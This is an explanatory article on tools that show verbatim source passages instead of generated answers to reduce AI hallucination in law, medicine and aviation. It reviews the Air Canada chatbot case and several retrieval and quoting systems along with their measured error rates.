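# Showing source passages instead of generated answers to limit harm from AI hallucination

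## Why a tool might show sources and write no answer

A passage-only tool uses a language model to interpret a person's question, searches a fixed collection of trusted documents, and replies with passages copied unchanged from them, without writing an answer of its own. Language models sometimes produce false statements that read just as well as true ones. In fields such as law and medicine, these can harm a reader's finances or health, so the design appeals to developers there. However, readers have to work out for themselves what the passages mean for their case.

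### Where false answers come from

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes a reply one likely word at a time. Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, contrast this with a database, which stores records and looks them up. A language model absorbs its training text in a more indirect and abstract form, so its output tends to be fluent whether or not it is true.

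In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model of the time for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation is statistical. A model can learn spelling from examples because it follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. For facts without a pattern, this implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

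The rest of the explanation concerns how developers grade their models. Most standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues would prefer tests with an announced penalty for mistakes, large enough that guessing improves the expected score only above a stated level of confidence. That remedy is meant to change the model, whereas a passage-only tool leaves the model as it is and gives it no opportunity to state facts to the user.

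Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, but the word has had several meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later writers used it for false statements in general. An answer can therefore be a hallucination under one definition but not another. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked for his address. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address, the reply is true but contradicts the passage.

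For tools that search documents, a hallucination should be defined as generated text that is false or that is not supported by the documents it is supposed to rest on. Researchers divide unsupported text into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed from the source. If a news article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and the summary reports that the company beat it, the hallucination is intrinsic.

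### Retrieval, then writing

The usual remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. As Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, a search system first retrieves documents relevant to a query. A language model then writes an answer from them, usually with links to the sources.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) presents a typical case, an app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The app searches a fixed collection of 87 clinical guideline documents, cut into 63,650 passages. It picks the three passages that best match the nurse's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model writes an answer with citations.

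RAG reduces hallucinations, as several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues show, but a model still generates the answer. The retrieved passages influence which words it produces, but nothing in the basic mechanism confines it to what they support. In November 2023, Memon and West found an example in an early version of Google's generative search. When they typed the unfinished query "problems with abort", the system retrieved a newspaper article about women whose waters break too early in pregnancy. According to the article, infections were four times as common among women who then waited as among women who ended the pregnancy, and haemorrhages after birth were 2.4 times as common. The generated reply cited the article but reversed the comparison, presenting the same two figures as risks of having an abortion.

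*SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that run repeated searches autonomously, lists less dramatic causes of the same kind of error: passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict, and material that a model overlooks in the middle of a long input. In such systems, an invented claim in an early draft can also steer the next search and compound the error. When a search finds nothing conclusive, training under the usual grading still encourages the model to guess.

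What a model learned in training also affects how well it reads a text it is given. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten versions of every text, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with fictitious ones but keeping the reasoning needed to answer the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the substitutions, all nine models tested did worse on the fictitious texts, and the largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The models rarely gave the real-world answer from memory, so recall is not the main cause. Most of the models were fairly small, and the drop may not be the same size for the strongest ones. The finding still matters for law and medicine, where the decisive document is often a recent rule or an unusual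 case that a model has not seen before.

Ren's measurements separate search from answer writing most clearly, and they show that good retrieval does not ensure a faithful answer. The search component, small enough to run on a phone, ranked third of seven, close to the best cloud systems. But giving the passages it found to the app's small language model left the answers, on average, no better or slightly worse. Ren also compared two writing models of the same size. The more helpful one made dangerous errors, while the one Ren chose was about twice as faithful to its sources and roughly matched a leading large model.

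### The Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own page on the subject, where Air Canada excluded requests made after travel.

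Moffatt relied on the reply, bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and later one home for $845.38, and applied for the reduction within the 90 days. After months of correspondence, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also supplied the link.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected both arguments, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

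The Air Canada case may not be an example of AI hallucination, though people often cite it as one. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so an employee may have written the faulty sentence in advance. A passage-only tool excludes sentences that a model makes up, but if the airline's staff had put the wrong rule into the documents, the tool would have shown it unchanged.

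The case is better evidence that linking to a source may not be enough. The chatbot linked to the correct rule, but Moffatt relied on its answer, which Rivers found reasonable. A tool that displayed the relevant passage from the bereavement page, instead of a summary and a link, would have shown the exclusion before Moffatt paid. Taranukhin, Ravi and colleagues (2024) mention the incident in *Empowering Air Travelers* when explaining why their chatbot for Canadian air passengers shows passages and writes no answer.

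The Moffatt case also shows what "high-stakes" means in this field: someone acts on the answer and bears the loss if it is wrong. Without the wrong answer, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare or waited fifteen months for a decision on the money. In other settings the loss can be larger and harder to reverse. In *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) give the example of medical reviewers who miss a relevant trial, draw the wrong conclusion about a treatment, and so expose patients to a less effective one. Changing how the results are presented would not fix this, because the failure is in the search. They add that lay people looking up health or legal questions often need help judging whether what they find is credible.

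### Three ways to reply

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) provides terms for comparing designs. An extractive reply consists of the source's own words. An abstractive reply rewords them, leaves things out, adds to them or draws inferences from them. A list of search results with snippets is extractive, and a chatbot's answer without citations is abstractive.

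One example is the question "What is the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon?" A sentence on one web page describes Ganymede as the largest moon in the solar system, and a sentence on another gives Ganymede's diameter. Neither sentence answers the question alone.

A passage-only tool shows the source passages and lets the reader combine them. Its main advantage is that the reader gets the authority's own wording and can see where it came from. People seem to want this when much depends on the answer. In a survey of 200 people by Worledge and colleagues, respondents who had used both search engines and uncited chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions.

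A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotations with a few generated words, for example: Jupiter's largest moon is Ganymede, which "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)". The quotation marks show which words the model supplied, and software can check that the quoted words match the source. The reader still gets a single connected reply and only has to check that it does not take the quotations out of context.

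A tool that generates answers with citations would write its own sentence, such as "Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, is 5,268 km across," and cite both pages. The answer can combine many documents, leave out what is irrelevant and address the person's situation, and the citations let the person check it. Hagen and colleagues report that one of the seminar's working groups judged RAG better than ranked search results for any question that requires synthesis.

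Generated answers differ in how closely they are meant to follow their sources. Worledge and colleagues define a paraphrase as a sentence that carries the same information as the quotations it cites. An "entailed" sentence must follow from its quotations but may carry less information, so it can condense several steps of reasoning into a conclusion. A fully abstractive sentence may also contain claims with no citation. Most research on cited answers aims for entailment, but a system built for it can still write sentences that its quotations don't support.

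### The argument and the objection

Hallucinations are faults in generated text, so a tool that shows source passages and writes no answer cannot make up an answer. This follows from the design, whether the model is weak or strong. The guarantee is narrow, though, because the passages may be irrelevant, incomplete, out of date or wrong. The language model also still interprets the question, and if it does so incorrectly, the tool can show accurate text about something else.

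The basic objection is that someone still has to synthesize the sources. Worledge and colleagues write that search engines place this burden on the user, who must find the relevant lines and combine them across sources. Removing the written answer shifts the risk of misreading the passages from the model to the reader. In the example of the newspaper article on pregnancy risks, a hurried reader shown the original sentence could also lose track of which women the study compared with which. A count of the tool's hallucinations would not include this error, because the tool would have quoted the source accurately.

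Readers have one advantage over the model because they know their own circumstances, including those they did not think to type in. But many lack the legal or medical background to see which circumstances matter. The choice between showing sources and writing an answer therefore depends on whether the reader or the model would make fewer and less serious mistakes with the same passages, which could easily differ between a lawyer and a stranded passenger.

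Specialists disagree. Before the seminar, Hagen and colleagues asked participants whether RAG would replace ranked search for end users, and 16 answered no and 13 yes. Their answers were predictions about habits more than judgements about safety, but one participant who voted no accepted generated answers for factual questions and rejected them for decisions, a distinction that also bears on safety. Another working group wanted to reverse the priorities, under the name "generation-augmented retrieval", and build tools that keep people engaged with the sources themselves.

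Taranukhin and colleagues concede that they assumed users could understand and apply the legal text, which "might not hold true for everyone". They plan to add simplified summaries and answers that combine several passages, which would reintroduce generated text.

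## How tools that show only source text work

The chatbot that Taranukhin and colleagues built for Canadian air passengers is a good worked example because they published every step, including the instructions they gave the language model. They built it to relieve volunteers who answer travellers' questions about delays, cancellations and baggage. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, only turns the traveller's question into sub-queries, which the traveller can see. The passages and links in the reply come from the knowledge base.

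### From a message to a set of passages

In the main example, a traveller with a cancelled flight and damaged luggage asks whether they can "get on another flight without paying more" and what to do about the luggage.

The chatbot first rewrites the message so that it makes sense on its own. An opening message like this one needs little change, but later messages often depend on earlier ones. In another example, a traveller asks about compensation for a cancelled flight and a lost bag, then about the time limit for "filing a luggage claim". Read alone, that could mean a claim for damaged, delayed or lost luggage. GPT-4 receives the conversation along with the new message, and the chatbot searches for the deadline for lost-luggage claims. GPT-4 is also instructed to be as concise as possible and keep only necessary information, so it selects which of the traveller's details to include.

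GPT-4 then splits the rewritten message into sub-queries. Its instructions are to identify the information a reply needs and list it as no more than three questions, each about a single point. For the cancelled flight and damaged luggage, it produces "What are the policies for getting on another flight after a flight cancellation?" and "What steps should be taken when luggage is damaged during a flight?" Separate searches help because few passages cover both rebooking and damaged bags. A single search on the whole message could favour a passage that mentions both over one that fully answers either question.

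To find passages, the chatbot uses another model that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Such models learn to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a search can find a passage that shares hardly any words with the question. The chatbot compares each sub-query's vector, q, with each passage's vector, p, by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

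cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real vectors of this kind contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

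For each sub-query, the chatbot keeps up to five passages that score above 0.7. If no passage does, it drops the sub-query. It then displays each remaining sub-query with its passages and links to the source pages, so a reply with three sub-queries can contain fifteen passages. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a passage has a 70% chance of being relevant. Some models give fairly high scores even to unrelated texts, so a sensible cutoff for one model can be too strict or too lax for another.

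For the damaged luggage, the traveller in the example gets a step-by-step guide to inspecting the bag at the carousel, photographing and filming the damage, and reporting it at the airport. This would help almost anyone. For the cancelled flight, the traveller gets a passage on flights departing from the European Union or the European Economic Area. According to the passage, the airline must let passengers choose between cancelling the trip with a refund and continuing it on the earliest available flight or a later one.

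The traveller never mentioned a route, though. If the cancelled flight was from Vancouver to Toronto, the passage accurately describes rules that don't apply. The traveller also asked about rebooking "without paying more", but GPT-4's sub-query covers only policies for getting on another flight, and the passage, as the paper prints it, does not mention extra charges. A careful reader could notice both problems, but someone standing at an airport counter might not.

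### The knowledge base

Taranukhin and colleagues built the knowledge base from 88 web pages containing details of regulations, instructions for handling common travel problems and a glossary of legal terms. Most of the pages came from the Practical Guides of Air Passenger Rights, an advocacy group, and from the Know Your Rights section of the Canadian Air Passenger Protection website.

Gábor Lukács, one of the chatbot's authors, belongs to Air Passenger Rights. The group's volunteers know which questions travellers ask, which probably made the collection more useful. But the group has a position in disputes over passenger rights, and the paper describes Canada's regulations as deficient and questions the federal regulator's impartiality. Copying a passage exactly preserves its writer's viewpoint. A practical guide from such a group may be entirely correct, but it is an interpretation of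 the law, and an airline could contest it more easily than the regulation itself.

The developers split most pages at their headings, so a passage is usually one section of a page. They left the step-by-step guides whole. Shorter passages make the search more precise and give the traveller less to read. But a rule and its exception can end up in different passages if they were under separate headings, and the search may find only one.

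Taranukhin and colleagues also acknowledge that the collection limits what the chatbot can answer. If a regulation changes and nobody updates the pages, the chatbot will keep showing the old rule, in its original wording and with a working link.

### What the retrieval scores mean

Taranukhin and colleagues tested the search on 40 questions, scoring the top five results for each. Precision, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, was 0.78. Recall, the share of relevant passages that the search retrieved, was 0.83. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.80.

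For a traveller who gets five passages, this means about four will be relevant. About one relevant passage in six will be missing. Irrelevant passages take time to read and can mislead someone who doesn't recognize that they concern another situation. Missing passages are the more serious problem because the traveller can't see them. The scores also count all missing passages equally, so one that merely repeats a rule already on the screen counts as much as one containing a filing deadline, without which the traveller could lose the claim.

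The fourth score, mean average precision, was 0.88. It is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the list. For each question, the evaluator goes down the list, calculates the precision at every relevant passage and averages those values. The evaluator then averages the results over all questions. The score suggests that irrelevant passages tended to come late in the list, which helps people who stop reading early.

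These results are good for a small collection, but 40 questions are too few to reveal rare failures. The scores also don't separate errors in the search from errors in the steps before it, such as a misread message. If a traveller describes a delay, a missed connection, a lost bag and a refused refund, the limit of three sub-queries forces GPT-4 to merge two of the problems or leave one out.

Dropping a sub-query that finds nothing creates another kind of error. If the search had found no passage about damaged luggage, the traveller would have seen only the rebooking passages, with no notice that half the message had gone unanswered. The traveller might then have concluded that nothing could be done about the luggage, when the collection just didn't cover it. The chatbot could avoid this by keeping the sub-query on the screen with a note that no passage matched.

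### What the sub-queries add

Showing the sub-queries lets travellers check how the chatbot interpreted their message. A traveller with a damaged bag who sees a sub-query about lost luggage can tell, without reading the passages below it, that they answer a different question, and can rephrase. The sub-queries also act as headings, which helps when a reply contains ten or more passages.

The sub-queries are less useful for spotting what is missing. The traveller has to remember asking about cost and compare the message with the list to notice that the chatbot has dropped that question. The sub-queries are also the only part of the reply that a language model writes. A question asserts little, but it can assume something false. For example, "How much compensation is due for a delay caused by a storm?" would suggest that some compensation is due, even if the passage below it explained that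 none was.

Taranukhin and colleagues compared the whole chatbot with Google in a small user study, so their results cannot show how much the sub-queries contributed. A direct test would give two groups the same passages, show the sub-queries to only one group, include some questions the chatbot misread, and compare how often each group noticed the misreadings.

### What the chatbot cannot do yet

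Taranukhin and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbot cannot ask follow-up questions, a limit that the irrelevant European passage illustrates. If a traveller doesn't give the origin and destination, the chatbot may be unable to tell whether Canadian, European or American rules apply. The researchers plan to let it ask for missing details. This seems the most valuable of their planned changes, because it would fix a common cause of irrelevant passages without adding any generated statements about the law.

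Taranukhin and colleagues plan to summarize and combine passages and to relate them to the traveller's situation. These plans are harder to reconcile with the design, because the researchers also want to keep "a strict zero-hallucination policy". In their 40-question test, more than a quarter of the answers that a model wrote from the right documents contained hallucinations. They leave open how to add synthesis without losing accuracy.

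Other developers' tools quote a line or a phrase rather than the whole section that the chatbot shows. These shorter quotations leave less to read and can be combined in a short reply, but they also give the language model more influence over what the reader sees.

### Letting ordinary software copy the text

A language model told to quote a document generates the quotation word by word, as it generates everything else, rather than copying the text directly. It can therefore change a word, and the quotation marks make the error look more reliable.

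*Deterministic Quoting* (Willison, 2024) describes a simple way around this that Matt Yeung, a developer, proposed for healthcare. Each retrieved passage has a unique reference. The language model puts that reference in its reply where a quotation should go, and an ordinary database lookup replaces it with the stored text. The quoted text never passes through the model, so the model cannot alter it. The display visually distinguishes exact quotations from generated text. Willison points out that the model may still pick a misleading quotation or add invented details around it.

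*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to single lines of British clinical guidelines and leaves out the generated text. A language model first picks the guideline that best fits a clinician's question. It then receives that guideline with numbered lines and returns the numbers of the lines needed for an answer. Software fetches and displays those lines.

Ive and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on 646 questions, 96 of them about short acute-care guidelines from a London hospital. In one alternative, the model copied out the relevant sentences itself. In another, it labelled each sentence it extracted as an answer, a required detail or a safety-critical point. A more elaborate version imitated a junior doctor by having one model draft an answer from memory and another look for guideline sentences that supported or corrected it.

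Selecting line numbers worked best overall, recovering up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers and beating direct copying with both large and small models. In longer and wordier documents, some alternatives did better, recovering up to 97% of the terms. The versions designed for safety included less irrelevant text but systematically left out material that belonged in the answer. A short, precise extract can therefore be more dangerous than a longer one if it omits a contraindication.

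For the London hospital's guidelines, clinicians created the reference answers by selecting lines, so the test may have favoured a method that also selects lines. These guidelines average 746 words over 73 lines, or about ten words a line, so a dose can easily be on one line and the condition for giving it on the next. The software guarantees that each line is genuine, but the model still has to include both lines.

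Choosing a single guideline is also risky, because if the model picks the wrong one, every line it selects will be accurate text about another condition. Ive and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that questions on a hospital ward usually concern one main problem, and that guidelines normally have sections for patients who also have other illnesses.

### Quoting by word position

Aircraft maintenance has similar requirements, because technicians must follow certified manuals. *SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a tool that extracts text from a document. The model supplies the document's identifier and the positions of the first and last words to extract. When asked what a certain light aircraft is for, the model should return positions 149 and 153 in the relevant passage, and the tool then extracts "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

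Language models turned out to be poor at counting words. In one test, Signé and colleagues gave two models the exact text to find and asked only for its position. The models extracted exactly the right text 3% and 6% of the time when they had to work out the positions themselves, and 59% and 76% of the time when the researchers numbered every word in the input. A wrong position yields genuine text from the manual, but with the wrong beginning or end.

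On 100 questions about the aircraft's manual, extraction scored better than ordinary RAG on an automatic measure of consistency with the source. With Meta's Llama model, for example, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.94 out of 1. But Llama's freely written answers were closer to the reference answers than its extracts were. Each extract is one continuous stretch of text, so the method cannot yet answer a question that needs two passages. And if the search has not found the answer, a model told to extract something will extract irrelevant text. Signé and colleagues want to let the model report that the passages contain no answer.

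A later method keeps the fluency of a written answer and guarantees only the quotations. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, intervene while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, l(v), and converts the scores into probabilities. Normally any token can come next. Once the model writes an opening square bracket, which marks the start of a quotation, the software changes the scores:

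- l′(v) = l(v) if v continues an exact stretch of text in a retrieved passage, or if v is the closing bracket
- l′(v) = −∞ for every other token

A score of minus infinity becomes a probability of zero. If a passage contains "August 2, 1955" and no other date in August, a model that has written "August" inside the brackets can only continue with "2" or end the quotation. After the closing bracket, it writes freely again.

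Signé and colleagues compared this constraint with simply instructing the model to put quotations in brackets. With instructions alone, between 64% and 87% of the bracketed quotations from three fairly small models appeared word for word in the source. In the worst case, a medical test with the model Mistral Nemo, the figure was 37%. With the constraint, it was between 98% and 100% in every test. In one example, the source described a personality test "open to anyone irrespective of experience", and the unconstrained model quoted this as "anyone in the general public". The quotation is false, though close in meaning, and such a paraphrase may not be good enough when the source is a maintenance manual or a statute.

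The few remaining failures occur when the model produces the opening bracket and the first letter of the next word as a single token. The software checks for the bracket alone, so it does not detect that a quotation has begun. The constraint also slows the model down. On longer medical texts, an answer took six to seven seconds with the constraint and about two without it.

Requiring exact quotation had less effect on whether the model quoted the right text. On questions about aviation and space, the model Qwen3 quoted exactly the reference answer 40.0% of the time with the constraint and 39.7% without it. On medical exam questions, two of the three models improved, and Mistral Nemo rose from 31% to 42%. As Signé and colleagues acknowledge, the model still selects which words to quote. It can also end a quotation at any point, including just before an "unless" that introduces an exception.

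### Choosing the words that matter

The research group KR Labs has concentrated on this selection step. Its open-source software package, *Verbatim RAG*, retrieves passages, extracts exact stretches of text from them and arranges these in a reply with citations. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes the original version, which was built to answer questions from health records. A language model drafts a template for each question, and the system fills it with sentences copied from the records. KR Labs says the replies consist entirely of exact passages, but when a model drafts the template, the words that introduce each quotation are generated, so the result is a quoted answer.

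*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) uses a public library of more than 100,000 research papers on computational linguistics as its source. To test how well models select text, the team retrieved five passages for each of 20 artificial search queries. Researchers from the team then marked the words in each passage that best answered the query. They found nothing relevant in 53 of the 100 passages.

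The main score is word-level F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the words a model selected that the researchers had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the model selected. Recski and colleagues got the best result from a small model they trained for the task on thousands of examples labelled by a much larger language model, Qwen 3.6. The small model scored higher than Qwen, though it has only 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and runs on an ordinary processor.

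| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, the best language model tested | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6, told to select more broadly | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, told to select more broadly | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

None of these scores is high. About a third of the words the small model selected were ones the researchers had not marked, and it missed more than half of the words they had marked. Mistral Small found far more of the relevant text but also selected irrelevant text around it. The small model selected nothing from 60 passages, so it must have missed at least seven that contained relevant text. Mistral Small selected nothing from only 35, so it must have extracted text from at least 18 passages that contained nothing relevant.

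Which error is worse depends on the use. A researcher looking for related work may prefer the small model because it filters out poor search results. For a nurse checking a dose, the missing half could matter more than the extra reading.

The task itself is part of the difficulty, because people may also disagree about which words answer a query. For one query about parsing, a branch of computational linguistics, Recski and colleagues reduced a 4,700-character description of an algorithm to one 92-character sentence, but kept three quarters of another passage. They expect narrower subjects to allow clearer rules about what to select. They did not measure how far their annotators agreed, and they note that the benchmark is small. The five-point difference between the small model and GLM-5 is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other, but the trade-off between missing text and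 irrelevant text is large enough to take seriously.

### Using the model only to rank

A tool can also use the language model only to rank documents, without having it select any words. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2025) presents such a system for aircraft maintenance. According to Jo, regulations require technicians to read the certified manual, so even a perfect paraphrase would not be acceptable. Finding the right procedure is slow because manuals can run to tens of thousands of pages and contain tasks with nearly identical names, such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal".

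A technician describes the job in everyday language, and a vector search finds the 50 tasks whose titles and chapter headings match best. The language model receives only the technician's description and these titles and headings, and returns a list of numbers that reorders the tasks. It never receives the procedures and has no opportunity to write about them. If it returns anything other than a valid list, the system uses the search's original order. The technician then opens the chosen procedure in the airline's existing document viewer.

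Jo tested the ranking on about 49,600 artificial queries. Vector search alone put the correct task first 61% of the time and among the first five results 85% of the time. Re-ranking with a large language model raised these figures to 79% and 92%. The model improved the ranking without writing anything that a technician would read.

Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline also tried the system. In 179 of 197 searches, the right task was among the first ten results, and a search took 18 seconds on average. They estimated that finding a task normally took them about six minutes and had taken 15 minutes early in their careers. The system probably does save time, but less than this comparison suggests. The usual times are estimates from memory, and the technicians received the official name of each task and only had to rephrase it. In practice, a technician may start from a symptom and not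 know which task to look for. Searches in English, the language of the manuals, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 86% for searches in Korean.

These results come from a replica of the airline's viewer, and Taranukhin and colleagues call their chatbot a prototype, so neither study shows how such a tool performs in everyday work.

Text can also change before any search begins, as it did in the aircraft system. Jo used an AI model to transcribe the manuals' pages for a preview, and it got just under 2% of the characters wrong. One wrong digit in a part number or a tightening force could matter, so technicians have good reason to work from the original page. When Recski and colleagues converted research papers to plain text, their software replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. A tool that copies passages exactly from its knowledge base will also copy any errors and gaps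 from the conversion, and readers can find them only by opening the original document.

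## How often answers written from retrieved documents are wrong

Taranukhin and colleagues measured how often a language model hallucinates even when it is given the correct documents. They had the model answer the 40 questions on air passengers' rights from their user study, as in ordinary RAG, and graded the answers by hand, counting both false and unsupported content as hallucination.

Eleven of the 40 answers (27.5%) contained a hallucination. Four included false information, nine included information that was not in the documents, and two of the 11 did both.

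The two faults harm travellers differently. A false filing deadline can make a traveller lose a claim. An unsupported statement may well be true, since the model may have learned it in training, but the traveller can't confirm it from the documents or show an airline where it comes from. The 10% is the relevant figure for someone worried only about false statements, and the 27.5% for someone who has to cite a source.

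Forty questions also leave a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate a proportion from a small sample. For a share p of n cases, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.275 and n = 40, the limits are 16% and 43%. For false answers alone (4 out of 40), the limits are 4% and 23%. These intervals account only for chance in which questions were sampled. Grading mistakes would add to the uncertainty.

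### What "zero hallucinations" means

Taranukhin and colleagues compare the 27.5% with a rate of zero for their own chatbot. That zero follows from the chatbot's design, not from grading its replies. It would be the same however many questions they tested, so it doesn't measure how good the replies are.

The comparison also leaves out the search. The model that wrote the answers received the correct documents, whereas a traveller using either kind of tool gets whatever the search finds. In the separate retrieval test, about a fifth of the passages were irrelevant. A RAG system with the same search would write from the same flawed results, so its error rate in practice could be higher than 27.5%. The passage-only chatbot would still score zero, however poor the passages were. A fairer test would give both tools the same search results and grade what travellers concluded from each.

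Companies that sell legal research tools have made similar claims about tools that do write answers. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that the company's tool, when asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, named a real case by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that it linked to a real document, and the answer was wrong.

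### Commercial legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial RAG tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They asked each tool 202 questions, including bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree and questions with a mistaken premise. They registered the questions before testing to avoid picking ones that happened to produce errors.

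An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers with no citation for their main claims. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI on a similar share and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate stayed down mainly because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. It produced about as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones.

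Taranukhin and colleagues note that their 27.5% falls within this range, but the two studies counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. Magesh and colleagues included errors that began in the search and did not count true but uncited statements as hallucinations. They also deliberately chose hard questions, so their rates are not estimates for everyday legal research.

Their analysis of causes is more useful for judging a passage-only tool. They compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and looked for likely contributing causes. An answer could have more than one. Errors in reasoning about the text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. Failure to find the best sources contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of those from Lexis+ AI.

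Showing passages would help with the reasoning errors. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The opinion was describing an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which owned the game, and a lawyer shown the sentence could have seen the words "Linden announced". But showing passages would not help when the search finds the wrong source. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. A passage-only tool with the same search would have shown accurate text about the wrong subject.

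### Cancer questions inside and outside the source

A Japanese study of cancer information shows most clearly how much the choice of documents matters. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built six chatbots, three with GPT-4 and three with GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot used the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, which medical professionals write and review, one used the top Google results, and one had no documents.

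Each chatbot received 62 questions and an instruction to admit when it did not know the answer. The cancer website covered half of the questions. The other half were about topics it did not cover, which people had raised on a public question-and-answer site.

| Source and model | Covered: answered (of 31) | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: answered (of 31) | Not covered: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
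| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

Nishisako and colleagues calculate their rates from all the questions, including those a chatbot declined. On the uncovered questions, the chatbots using Google search have rates of 19% and 35%. Among the answers they gave, the rates are 38% and 50%, no better than the 35% and 32% for chatbots with no documents. Web search made the chatbots decline more of these questions, but there is no sign that it made their answers safer.

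The researchers did not check the web pages behind those answers. They suspect that some pages contained misinformation that the models repeated. If so, showing passages from those pages would also have passed on the misinformation.

Restricting the source left many questions unanswered. The GPT-4 chatbot that used the cancer website made no errors but answered only 22 of the 62 questions. It correctly declined 31 questions that the website didn't cover, though this leaves patients to look elsewhere. It also declined nine whose answers were on the website. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search or the way they stored the pages may have caused this, in which case a tool that shows only source passages could have failed on the same questions.

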